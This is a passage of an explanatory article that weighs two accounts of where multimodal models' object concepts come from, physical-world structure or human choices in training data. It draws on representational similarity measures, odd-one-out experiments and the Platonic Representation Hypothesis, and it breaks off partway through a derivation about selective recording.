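# Do the object concepts of multimodal neural networks reflect the world or human-made training data?

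## What are the two explanations, and what does each predict?

An object concept is what a person or machine uses to treat different things as one kind of object. For example, a chipped mug, a china teacup and a paper cup all count as cups. Neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many internal values to fit examples, form groupings that do much the same job. They place animals near animals, food near food, and tools and vehicles in groups of their own. This is true of networks that learn from text, networks that learn from images, and multimodal models, which take in more than one kind of input (here mostly images and text). *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had models pick the odd one out of three objects, and found such groupings, which were fairly similar to human ones.

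Nobody programmed these groupings in, and there are two explanations for where they come from. According to the world explanation, the physical world has this structure and any good enough learner will find it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of this idea, and conjectures that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. According to the data explanation, people put the structure into the training data when they chose what to photograph, which pictures to keep, how to describe them and what categories to use. The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar objects. Concepts that come from the world should hold up even for objects that few people photograph, while concepts that come from the training data will have the same gaps as the data.

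### Comparing systems whose numbers have nothing in common

Given a photograph of a cup, a network computes a long list of numbers, called its representation or embedding of the photograph. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) give an example in which the lists for "cat" and "kitten" point in similar directions and the list for "truck" points somewhere else. We can picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, where two items are close when their points are. A single number in the list usually means nothing by itself. If someone trains the same network twice on the same data from different random starting values, the two lists for "cup" will differ, but the cup will have roughly the same neighbours both times.

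This rules out comparing two systems number by number. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, met the same problem in neuroscience, where nobody could say which unit of a computer model matched which channel of a brain recording. The solution is to compare tables of how different the items are from one another. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard version, which has one row and one column for each item, in the same order. Each cell holds a value for how different two items are, so the diagonal is all zeros. Because the rows and columns stand only for items, researchers can build these tables from brain scans, people's judgements or the inner layers of a network, and then compare them. In machine learning, the table usually holds similarities instead of differences and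 is called a kernel. Huh and colleagues fill theirs with inner products, which means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose two networks each use two numbers to describe four objects: a white cup, a grey truck, a grey mouse and a white horse. Network A has one number that separates human-made objects from animals and another that tracks size. Network B has one number for colour, followed by one that separates human-made objects from animals.

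| Object | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Truck | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| Mouse | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| Horse | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |

The lists look unrelated. The kernels do not:

| Pair | Similarity in A | Similarity in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, truck | 8 | 8 |
| Mouse, horse | 8 | 8 |
| Cup, mouse | −8 | −10 |
| Truck, horse | −8 | −10 |
| Cup, horse | −10 | −8 |
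| Truck, mouse | −10 | −8 |

Both networks separate man-made objects from animals, but they differ in which animal is more like a cup. In A it is the mouse, which is small like the cup, and in B it is the horse, which is white like the cup.

How well do the two agree overall? That depends on the score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the pairs in each table from most to least similar and correlates the two rankings. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because similarity in one system need not rise in step with similarity in another. Here the rank correlation is 0.5. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks, works on the values themselves. Shift each system's lists so that they average zero, and write K and L for the resulting kernels.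 Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over every cell, including the diagonal (each object's product with itself, here always 10). For networks A and B this comes to 1296/1312, or 0.99. The gap between 0.5 and 0.99 is no accident of the example. CKA weights each direction of difference by how much of the total variation it accounts for, so one broad split, such as made things against animals, can drown out every finer disagreement. Kornblith and colleagues themselves call the measurement of similarity an "ill-defined problem", because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score ought to reflect.

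### From a cup on a table to a concept in a model

Ramidi and Scharp explain how a dog is turned into data. One person photographs it, another describes it, and the picture and the words each become a list of numbers. The same process for a cup has seven steps, including the test added at the end.

1. There are things and events. Cups stand on tables, hold coffee and break when they fall. People have a hand even in this, since people make cups, but a factory that turns out cups changes the world and not the record of it.
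2. Someone records a part of this. An ordinary camera takes in the light that human eyes can see, with wavelengths of roughly 380 to 780 nanometres, and usually from about the height of a human eye.
3. Someone keeps a part of the recording. The photographer deletes the blurred shots, the people who assemble a dataset filter what remains, and image compression throws away detail that viewers seldom notice.
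4. People write about it. The caption may well be "breakfast with Anna", with no mention of a cup.
5. People impose categories. A list of labels may separate "cup" from "mug" or may lump both under "tableware". Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, make use of exactly this freedom: the same training item can serve different learning tasks, depending on its label.
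6. Engineers choose a network and a training objective. In self-supervised learning the network trains on raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word or a hidden patch of an image. In contrastive learning, training pulls together the representations of items that belong together, such as two views of one scene, and pushes apart those of items paired at random.
7. Researchers read the concept out, with objects and a test of their own choosing.

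Self-supervised learning removes the labels of step 5, but people still influence the training data by choosing what to record, keep and write.

The last step, measuring a model's concepts, also matters, because the same model can look strongly or only moderately human-like depending on the method. Du and colleagues measured the same models in two ways, by their choices in the odd-one-out task and by the distances between their internal lists, and compared the resulting tables for 48 objects. The two tables correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1, a text model, and at only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which handles images and text. For Qwen2-VL, the table built from choices correlated with the human one at 0.70 and the table built from distances at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the corresponding correlations were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49.

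### What would change if the world or the people were different

Any single trained model fits both explanations, because its data came from the world and was shaped by people. The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if only the world, or only the human influence on the data, had been different.

Suppose first that the world stays the same but people make different choices about how to record it. They photograph cups from below, describe them by owner instead of by use, and put them in the same category as hats because both are hollow. The world explanation predicts that the model's concept of a cup would stay much the same, still close to bowls and glasses, while the data explanation predicts that it would move towards hats.

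The two explanations also make different predictions if the world changes but people photograph, caption and label objects as before. In such a world, handles could be as common on plates and boxes as on hollow vessels, and people could drink from containers of every shape while still calling whatever they drink from a "cup". The world explanation predicts that the grouping would loosen or break up, because the physical regularities behind it would be gone. The data explanation predicts that it would survive, because people would still give these objects the same word and label.

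Each explanation can be defended when its prediction fails, and a fair experiment has to rule out both defenses. The world explanation applies only if the training data still carry enough information about the world. Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot arrive at the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information, so a model's failure to represent cups is not evidence against them if its training data contained no cups. A useful test would change the proportions, descriptions or category boundaries in the data and keep the underlying information. A defender of the data explanation can attribute any structure that survives these changes to some human choice that the experiment did not vary.

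No one can rerun the history of photography, but researchers can run small artificial versions of that experiment. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, held a world of city locations fixed and varied the tasks that generated the training data. The answer may also differ between concepts. The distinction between animals and manufactured objects could follow the world, while the distinction between cups and mugs follows the captions.

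Some agreement between models may come from neither source, because shared design can produce a good deal of agreement before any learning takes place. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 written reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained networks, whose internal values were still random. The untrained networks agreed more with one another (CKA 0.864) than the trained ones did (0.612). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with the length of the lists, relative to the number of items, even when two representations are unrelated. But Usama and Chang found the same ordering with a score much less open to this fault, the share of each item's five closest neighbours that two networks have in common. That score was 0.592 for untrained networks and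 0.435 for trained ones, while the formula in Gröger and colleagues gives about 0.006 for unrelated networks.

These were text models, and it is less clear whether the same is true for images. Kornblith and colleagues found that small image networks trained on two different picture collections developed similar early layers, which were much less similar to those of untrained networks. This is compatible with Usama and Chang's finding, because they compared untrained networks only with each other. But it means that training can also make networks similar, and that a study of either explanation needs untrained networks as a baseline. People also partly determine how networks are designed. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that mimic human reasoning, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware.

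The other complication is that the world partly causes human choices. Ramidi and Scharp borrow an example from Søgaard, in which people describing a hiking trip write "mountain", "trail" and "camping" close together because they encountered those things together. To the extent that people's words follow patterns in the world, captions carry the world's structure to the model, and both explanations are true of the same concept. The open question is how differently people facing the same world could have chosen, and how far a model would have followed them. Almost everyone would have to distinguish cups from dogs, but distinguishing cups from mugs seems much more optional.

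### Human-like, shared and true

People often conflate three claims about models' concepts: that they resemble human concepts, that different models share them, and that they match the world. Each claim needs its own evidence. Comparing models with human judgements gives evidence about the first, and comparing models with each other gives evidence about the second, but neither method compares the concepts with the world.

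Ramidi and Scharp observe that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" occupy almost the same position in their respective embeddings, near the words for serpent and monster, and that pictures of dragons likewise lie close to pictures of serpents. Dragons don't exist, so a concept can be human-like and widely shared without matching an object in the world. A defender of the world explanation could fairly reply that people assembled dragons out of real snakes and lizards, but the combination still came from people. Huh and colleagues separate the possibility that all strong models represent things alike from their own further claim that what the models share reflects reality. Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five possibilities: that a common structure exists, that it is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental level of reality.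 Evidence that a common structure exists does not establish that it is accurate.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state of a network occurs whenever the input shows a dog, and also when it shows a horse in bad light, the state could stand for dogs, or for dogs and badly lit horses. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't determine which, because that network may mix up the same cases. They allow a weaker reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For a collection of photographs, that structure includes the photographers, so on this reading the world explanation and the data explanation are compatible.

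Usama and Chang found that their trained models were more alike on reasoning problems that at most 4 of the 14 could solve (CKA 0.897) than on problems that at least 10 could solve (0.830). This is the opposite of what we would expect if agreement between models were a sign of truth, though the gap is modest and the study tested reasoning problems rather than objects. School mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest, after the fact, that arithmetic has so few correct methods that models which succeed at it have to resemble one another.

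## What did the odd-one-out experiments find?

The main evidence that models' object concepts resemble human ones comes from the odd-one-out task. Someone sees a horse, a dog and a bus and has to pick the odd one out. Most people would pick the bus, because the other two are animals, but a person thinking about ways to travel might pick the dog. Millions of these choices together show which objects a person or a model treats as alike.

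In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2025, Du and colleagues collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two models, both now several generations old. OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 took only text, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 also took images. The objects came from a database of 1,854 everyday things that Hebart, Dickter and colleagues introduced in *THINGS* (2019). Each model's choices cover about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of these objects. The models judged the same triplets that 12,340 people had already judged for *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, released in 2023.

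### From choices to dimensions

Outsiders cannot read the internal lists of numbers in closed models such as these two, so Du and colleagues used the choices to build a new list of numbers for each object. Their method, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), finds numbers that would explain those choices.

1. Give every object a list of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the number there stands for how much of some property the object has. Nobody decides in advance what the properties are, and no number may fall below zero.
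2. For each triplet, work out how similar each of the three pairs is by taking the dot product of their lists, the same calculation that filled the kernels of networks A and B.
3. Turn the three similarities into probabilities with a function called softmax. The probability that objects i and j belong together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

   P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

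4. Adjust the lists to make −Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ |x| as small as possible. The first term rewards lists that make the actual choices probable. The second is a penalty on every number above zero, so most numbers shrink to nothing and each object keeps only a few properties.
5. Discard any dimension on which every object scores below 0.1, and sort the rest by their total weight.

Suppose the method has found two dimensions, one for animals and one for transport. The horse scores (2, 1) on them, the dog (1, 0) and the bus (0, 1). The dot product is 2 for horse and dog, 1 for horse and bus, and 0 for dog and bus. Softmax gives these pairs probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model therefore predicts that the bus will be the odd one out two times in three, and the dog about one time in four.

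The ban on negative numbers stops one property from cancelling another, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. It also pushes the result towards a list of separate properties, whether or not the model stores objects that way. But the method alone does not make dimensions interpretable. When Du and colleagues applied it to random representations, nobody could interpret the resulting dimensions.

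Both models have 66 dimensions, like the people, because Du and colleagues chose that number. They kept each model's top 66 to match the 66 that earlier work had found in the human choices, and because the remaining dimensions added little.

### How human-like were the results?

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
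| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that match a human one, out of 66 | 31 | 42 | |

The top row shows how accurately each system's 66 dimensions predict that system's own choices on triplets that SPoSE had not used. It does not show how often a model agreed with people. The noise ceiling is the best score that any prediction could reach, given that the same system sometimes answers the same question differently. Du and colleagues estimated it for the models by repeating 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each.

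Du and colleagues report that the dimensions reach 87.1%, 85.9% and 95.4% of their ceilings. Guessing would score 33.3%, and counting only the part above guessing lowers the figures to about 74%, 74% and 91%. The models' choices are orderly, and a short list of properties accounts for most of that order. A model whose concepts were orderly but completely unlike human ones could have scored equally well.

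The category test comes closer to human concepts. Du and colleagues used 1,112 objects from 18 THINGS categories, such as furniture and musical instruments, excluding objects that belonged to more than one. To classify each object, they averaged the lists for each category's members, leaving out the object itself, and chose the category with the nearest average. Chance was about 10%. SPoSE received no category names, so the models' choices must have followed these categories fairly closely.

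Du and colleagues counted a model's dimension as strongly related to a human one if the two correlated above 0.4 across the objects. That standard is generous, because a correlation of 0.4 means one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. At a looser threshold of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions, including animals, food, electronics and transport.

Some human dimensions, including white, red and black, had no counterpart in either model. The lack of colour dimensions is unsurprising in ChatGPT-3.5, which received only text, and *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) likewise found that ChatGPT models lag behind people on sensory and motor features. It is harder to explain in Gemini, which received the photographs and had dimensions for roundness and for dense clusters of small things. The models also made some finer distinctions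 than people did. ChatGPT-3.5 had one dimension for livestock and another for wild animals, and it separated frozen treats from hot drinks.

Gemini may still have a concept of red, because choices reveal only the properties that a system uses to make them. Du and colleagues make this point about people, whose choices showed no separate vegetable dimension even though people can obviously tell vegetables from other food. The instructions may also have affected Gemini's choices, since they told it to focus its judgment on the object.

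Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain activity recorded while people looked at photographs of natural scenes. Neither model had judged those scenes, so the researchers estimated the dimensions using CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with text. They trained a simple statistical model to predict each object's 66 numbers from CLIP's representation of it, then applied that model to the scenes. The ChatGPT-3.5 and human embeddings that they compared with the brain therefore both depend partly on CLIP.

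Two methods of comparison gave rather different results. When Du and colleagues compared similarity tables, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones and Gemini's about 85%. When they fitted a separate weighting of the dimensions to each small block of brain tissue, ChatGPT-3.5 rose to 90% and Gemini nearly equalled the human dimensions. This is expected, because fitting the weights can correct for a model that has the right properties but gives them the wrong importance. CLIP does not fully explain these results, since Gemini's dimensions matched several brain regions better than CLIP's did. The comparison adds a further resemblance to people but doesn't establish where the resemblance comes from.

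### The human choices inside the test

Human judgments shaped the set of objects in this experiment before any model was tested. Hebart and colleagues started from a list of about 40,000 American English words and two-word expressions, and kept the 8,671 nouns that people had rated as highly concrete. Their 21 exclusion rules then removed the moon, gardens, doctors and livers, as well as dragons and dinosaurs, which nobody can photograph. The researchers kept animal parts only if people use them, so the list includes "feather" but not "beak".

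Hebart and colleagues merged synonyms and separated words with several meanings, which left 3,228 objects. Online workers then named a photograph of each one, and the team removed 1,374 objects based on their answers. For 706 of these, the workers used a broader word, such as "bird" for a blue jay, and for another 630 they did not agree on a name. Each remaining object also needed at least 12 good photographs, which the team picked by hand, mostly from the web, favouring sharp pictures with the object in the middle. About 67% of the final objects are artificial and only about 11% are animate.

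These rules make sense for a database of things that people can recognise and name, but they gave objects with no agreed name or too few good pictures little chance of getting in. That removed many of the cases most useful for studying where concepts come from, namely objects that people rarely photograph and boundaries that people could have drawn elsewhere.

The text model, ChatGPT-3.5, needed even more help because it could not process the photographs. Du and colleagues gave it each object's name and a description from Google, Wikipedia or WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) lists the definitions of 128 THINGS objects, and those for "badger" and "bear" both describe mammals with strong claws. A model could pair the two by matching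 words, which may be why ChatGPT-3.5 beat Gemini in the category test.

Definitions cannot be the full explanation, however. Studdiford and colleagues gave their models only the objects' names, and the structure they recovered from a small text model, Llama 3.1 8B, still accounted for up to 42% of the variation in the human structure.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made the human choices and earned ten cents for every 20 triplets. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these workers were mainly English speakers comfortable with technology, though they think judgments of relative similarity vary little between groups. People also named the models' dimensions. Ten of the authors looked at 12 top-scoring images for each dimension and suggested a label of one or two words, and the lead authors chose the final names.

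Human-like concepts can reasonably be said to "emerge naturally", as the study's title has it, in the sense that nobody aimed for them. The models could do the task from a short instruction, and SPoSE recovered categories that nobody had given it. But people still influenced the concepts by writing the text from which the models learned.

That text already contains the categories. Hebart and colleagues compared word vectors, lists of numbers computed mainly from which words appear near each other in Google News articles, with 27 categories that online workers had proposed. In all 27, the vectors for objects in the category were more similar to one another than to those for objects outside it. The vectors also fitted the workers' categories better than they fitted WordNet's. Counting which words appear near each other was enough to group vegetables together, years before ChatGPT existed. As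 in the hiking example, though, journalists may mention carrots and onions together because people cook them together.

Du and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, arguing that the similarity between models and people, despite their different inputs, "suggests a convergence beyond data covariance", meaning beyond patterns that the data happen to share. ChatGPT-3.5 read definitions while people and Gemini saw photographs, but this difference in how the researchers presented the objects during the test is not evidence about the training data, which for both models included enormous amounts of human writing. Ramidi and Scharp also cite the study as part of their case for a common structure across different kinds of input. The study supports the existence of such a structure but is close to neutral on its origin, because either explanation would lead us to expect similar groupings.

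### Similar choices for different reasons

Two systems can also agree on the odd one out while relying on different properties. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for this in VGG-16, an older image network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 labelled categories. VGG-16 cannot answer questions, so they took its internal lists for 24,102 THINGS photographs and, in each set of three, treated the pair with the largest dot product as its choice. They applied a method closely related to SPoSE to 20 million of these choices and obtained 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 from the human choices.

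The two similarity tables correlated at 0.55, which looks like moderate agreement, but the dimensions behind them were of different kinds. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from humans and which from the network, rated most of the human ones as semantic, meaning they concern what a thing is or what people use it for. They rated far more of the network's dimensions as visual, such as green or stringy, or as a mixture of visual and semantic. Mahner and colleagues found the same visual bias in four other networks, though it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained on descriptions as well as images.

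Even dimensions that seemed to match differed on closer inspection. Humans and the network both had a dimension for animals, but the network's gave some animals very low scores and gave high scores to cages and mesh. This may be because its training photographs showed many animals behind bars, in which case the dimension partly reflects where people photograph animals. Mahner and colleagues had first studied the network's dimensions without comparing them to the human ones, for instance by generating images that scored as high as possible on each, and those tests seemed to confirm the labels. They found the mismatch only when they compared the images for the network's dimensions with those for the human dimensions.

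To find out which property a choice depends on, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probabilities. With the horse, the dog and the bus, removing the transport dimension raises the probability that the bus is the odd one out from 0.67 to 0.79. Removing the animal dimension instead lowers it to 0.21, so the choice of the bus depends mostly on that dimension. In a sizable fraction of real triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions. Du and colleagues ran the same analysis on their models and found that relying on different dimensions also explained some disagreements between the models and people. In one case, people chose by redness and ChatGPT-3.5 by whether the objects were protective.

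These results count against the simplest version of either explanation. VGG-16 learned from photographs of the world and human category labels, but neither led it to group objects by the dimensions that people use. A defender of the world explanation could argue that VGG-16 is too limited a learner to be a fair test, and CLIP gives that argument some support because it leans less on visual dimensions. But CLIP also learned from far more human language, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from a better learner or from more human data.

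### Asking the same model in a different way

If a model has a stable concept of a hammer, different tests should reveal the same concept. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this on an earlier generation of models, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They measured the similarities among these with three tasks, which were listing features, comparing objects in threes, and rating pairs on a seven-point scale. For people, the distances from one task explained 72% to 96% of the variation in the distances from another, even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other judgments from Americans.

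GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT-3.5, was much less consistent across tasks. The structure from its pair ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in the structures from its other two tasks. Its resemblance to people also varied widely. Its feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in the human feature lists, but its pair ratings accounted for only 14% of the variation in the human comparisons in threes. A study that used only one of these tasks could therefore have reported a very different degree of human-likeness depending on which task it chose.

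The weak correlation (0.38) between Qwen2-VL's choices and its internal distances may be only partly another case of this, because the two came from different parts of the system. Du and colleagues took the internal lists from the part that processes images, whereas the choices came from the whole system, including the language model that writes the answer. The choices were also much closer to the human ones than the image part was, which suggests that the language model supplied much of the resemblance.

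Newer models' choices depend heavily on the instructions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 453,642 triplets and counted how often the model picked the same object as a person. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is 68.7%.

| Model | Answers at once | Reasons step by step first |
|---|---|---|
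| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% |

The largest of the three models is the least human-like when it answers at once and the most human-like when it reasons first, though only the prompt differs between the two columns. Du and colleagues told both of their models to answer first and explain afterwards, so they may have underestimated the resemblance to people. But a model that writes out its reasons is producing the kind of explanation that people write, so the resemblance may come from the explanation more than from any stored concept of the objects.

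Prompting also does not easily make a model choose as people do. When E and colleagues named in the prompt the dimension that had mattered most to people in each triplet, the 4B model's agreement with human choices fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. Du and colleagues had expected prompts pointing to particular attributes to bring models closer to human choices. Further training on 80,000 human choices, each with a written reason, brought agreement to between 56% and 57% for all three models.

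The original finding has held up on the 48 objects for which researchers have choices on every possible triplet. When Qwen2.5-VL reasoned before choosing, its similarity table for these objects correlated with the human one at 0.73, close to the 0.70 that Du and colleagues found for Qwen2-VL.

Agreement between models and people also depends on whether the items are images or texts. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared human judgments with those of embedding models, which produce representations without answering questions. The multimodal models matched human judgments on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images and on 51.5% to 56.1% of comparisons between an image and a text. Agreement was lowest for comparisons between texts.

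More capable models don't automatically have more human-like concepts. Studdiford and colleagues found that several open models came closer to the human structure than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, even though the open models scored much lower on a standard reasoning benchmark. FastText, a small and much older method that represents each word as one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it, also did notably well.

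## Why might image and text models converge on the structure of the world?

The odd-one-out studies measured how human-like models' concepts are, but did not explain why a network that learns only from photographs and one that learns only from text should group objects alike. The best-known explanation is Huh and colleagues' argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

A camera turns part of the world into an image and a writer turns part of it into a sentence, so images and sentences are both projections of the same world, much as one cup can cast a shadow on the wall and another on the table. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" takes its name from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. The training data are the shadows, and the paper conjectures that models recover more and more of the statistics of the world that casts them, meaning how likely different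 events are and which of them tend to happen together.

### Three reasons for networks to agree

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that push different networks towards the same representation. One is the number of tasks, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell cups from dogs can rely on fur, straight edges or a table in the picture. If it also has to work out what would spill and what would break, most of those shortcuts stop working. Ordinary training already includes many tasks, since predicting the next word can mean recalling a fact in one sentence and finishing a sum in another.

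Capacity is another pressure toward convergence. If a training objective has a best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks will settle on different approximations. Two larger networks can express more, so both are more likely to reach the best representation.

A large network could still fit the data in a needlessly complicated way of its own. The third pressure, a preference for simple solutions, makes this less likely. Deep networks tend to find simple fits, partly because engineers penalise complicated ones and partly because training favours simple ones even without a penalty. Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency gets stronger as networks get larger.

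These are good reasons to expect networks to agree with each other, but weaker reasons to expect them to agree with the world. Training reduces error on a dataset. Huh and colleagues argue that with more data it also reduces error on reality, but this follows only if the dataset is a fair sample of reality. Training on more holiday photographs, for example, makes a model better at representing holiday photographs, which are not a fair sample of the world. People also choose the tasks. If nearly all the tasks depend on distinctions that people care about, the few representations that can handle every task will be good at making those distinctions but may miss other structure in the world.

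### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

The more precise part of the argument is a derivation for contrastive learners, the networks that train on matched and random pairs. Huh and colleagues imagine a world that consists of a sequence of separate events. Two events co-occur if they fall within some window of time, or equally of space. Write P(a, b) for the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of a and b, and P(a) for the probability of a on its own. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

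PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose cups and coffee each make up a tenth of all observations. They would occur together by chance in 1% of pairs. If they occur together in 2%, their PMI is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. A PMI of zero means that two things occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often.

The derivation then runs as follows.

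1. Make two kinds of training pairs. A positive pair consists of two observations that co-occurred, so a and b turn up as a positive pair with probability P(a, b). A negative pair consists of two observations drawn separately, so a and b turn up with probability P(a) × P(b).
2. Have the network guess which kind each pair is. It gives every observation a list of numbers, f(a), and uses the dot product f(a)·f(b) as its score. A standard function turns the score into a probability, with zero meaning even odds.
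3. Find the best possible score. If a share p of the training pairs are positive, the odds that a given pair is positive are p × P(a, b) to (1 − p) × P(a) × P(b). The network's error is lowest when its score equals the logarithm of these odds, which gives

   f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + log [p / (1 − p)].

   The last term is the same for every pair. With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs it is zero, and the right answer for cups and coffee is "positive" two times in three.
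4. Go from observations to events. If every event produces exactly one image, and every image comes from exactly one event, then counting images is the same as counting events. Two images have the same PMI as the events behind them.
5. Repeat this for text. If sentences also correspond one-to-one with events, they have the same PMI again, so

   f_image(a)·f_image(b) − c_image = PMI(a, b) = f_text(a)·f_text(b) − c_text,

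   where the two constants come from the last term in step 3.

One network was trained only on images and the other only on text, yet their kernels, or tables of similarities, are the same apart from a constant. Neither network needed training on images paired with captions.

The mathematics has some gaps. Step 3 assumes that dot products can reproduce the table of PMI values, which isn't possible for every table. Huh and colleagues prove that it is possible if the world is smooth enough, meaning that an event is sufficiently likely to recur close to itself. But their proof covers only worlds in which different events never co-occur more often than chance, so it doesn't cover a world in which cups and coffee tend to appear together. They acknowledge that the condition is somewhat strict, and argue that convergence doesn't need an exact match.

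Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise further problems in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They know of no evidence that the PMI table for a model's training data, which would cover billions of items, is simple enough to fit in the model's lists, which usually have no more than about 4,000 numbers. They also doubt that the result applies to language models and other networks that are not contrastive learners.

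Real models also match the prediction only partly. If two models' kernels were equal up to a constant, the models would agree on how far apart items are, not only on which items are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cites Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for model size and found that larger models agree more closely on which items are neighbours, but not more closely on the distances between them.

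### Colour in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues illustrate the derivation with colour, which can be compared across images, text and human perception. For images, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and sampled 300,000 pixel colours that lay within four pixels of one another. They sorted the colours into bins, counted which bins occurred together and computed PMI from the counts. Each bin was treated as a separate symbol, so the calculation had no built-in information about which colours are similar, such as that orange lies between red and yellow.

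For text, they took 20 colour words from an experiment in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They put each word into three short sentences, such as "This color is red", and ran these through two language models, one trained contrastively and one trained to fill in missing words. Then they arranged the colours from each source in three dimensions so that the distances matched the measured dissimilarities as closely as possible. They rotated and scaled the results to compare them with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. All the layouts were roughly the same.

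It is impressive that language models recover the layout of colours from text alone, but the study doesn't fully test the derivation because it never compares a network's distances with PMI for the same type of data. For images, Huh and colleagues computed PMI directly, without a network, so they didn't show that an image network would learn it. For text, they measured the networks' distances but did not compute the PMI of the colour words.

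Colour is also a favourable case for the world explanation. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, and surfaces shade gradually from light to dark, so similar colours lie side by side in almost any photograph. Photographers would find this pattern hard to avoid, but they can much more easily influence which objects appear together.

### When people record some combinations more than others

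The derivation shows that both networks arrive at the same PMI, but that PMI is calculated from the probabilities in step 1, which are those of the training pairs. Training pairs come only from events that someone recorded.

For example, in an invented world, every scene contains either a cow or a dog, and either a pasture or a road. Cows and dogs are each as likely to be on a road as in a pasture, so the PMI between any animal and setting is zero. Now suppose people find cows in pastures picturesque, so they keep all of those scenes and half of the rest.

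| Scene | Share of the world | PMI in the world | Kept | Share of the record | PMI in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, pasture | 0.20 | 0 | all | 0.33 | +0.13 |
| Cow, road | 0.20 | 0 | half | 0.17 | −0.22 |
| Dog, pasture | 0.30 | 0 | half | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Dog, road | 0.30 | 0 | half | 0.25 | +0.18 |

The kept scenes add up to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6 of the original scenes. Cows in pastures therefore make up 0.2/0.6, or a third, of the record. Cows appear in half of it and pastures in 7/12, so if the two were independent, they would appear together in 7/24. The PMI is log [(1/3) / (7/24)] = log (8/7), or +0.13. For cows on roads, the same calculation gives log 0.8, or −0.22.

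Suppose that each kept scene has exactly one image and one caption, as the derivation requires. A network trained on the images and a network trained on the captions will then learn exactly the same associations. Both will associate cows with pastures, although the world has no such association. Both will also associate dogs with roads, even though nobody favoured scenes of dogs on roads.

The same thing happens in general. Let s(a, b) be the share of scenes containing both a and b that people keep, s(a) and s(b) the shares for scenes containing a and for scenes containing b, and s the share of all scenes. Then

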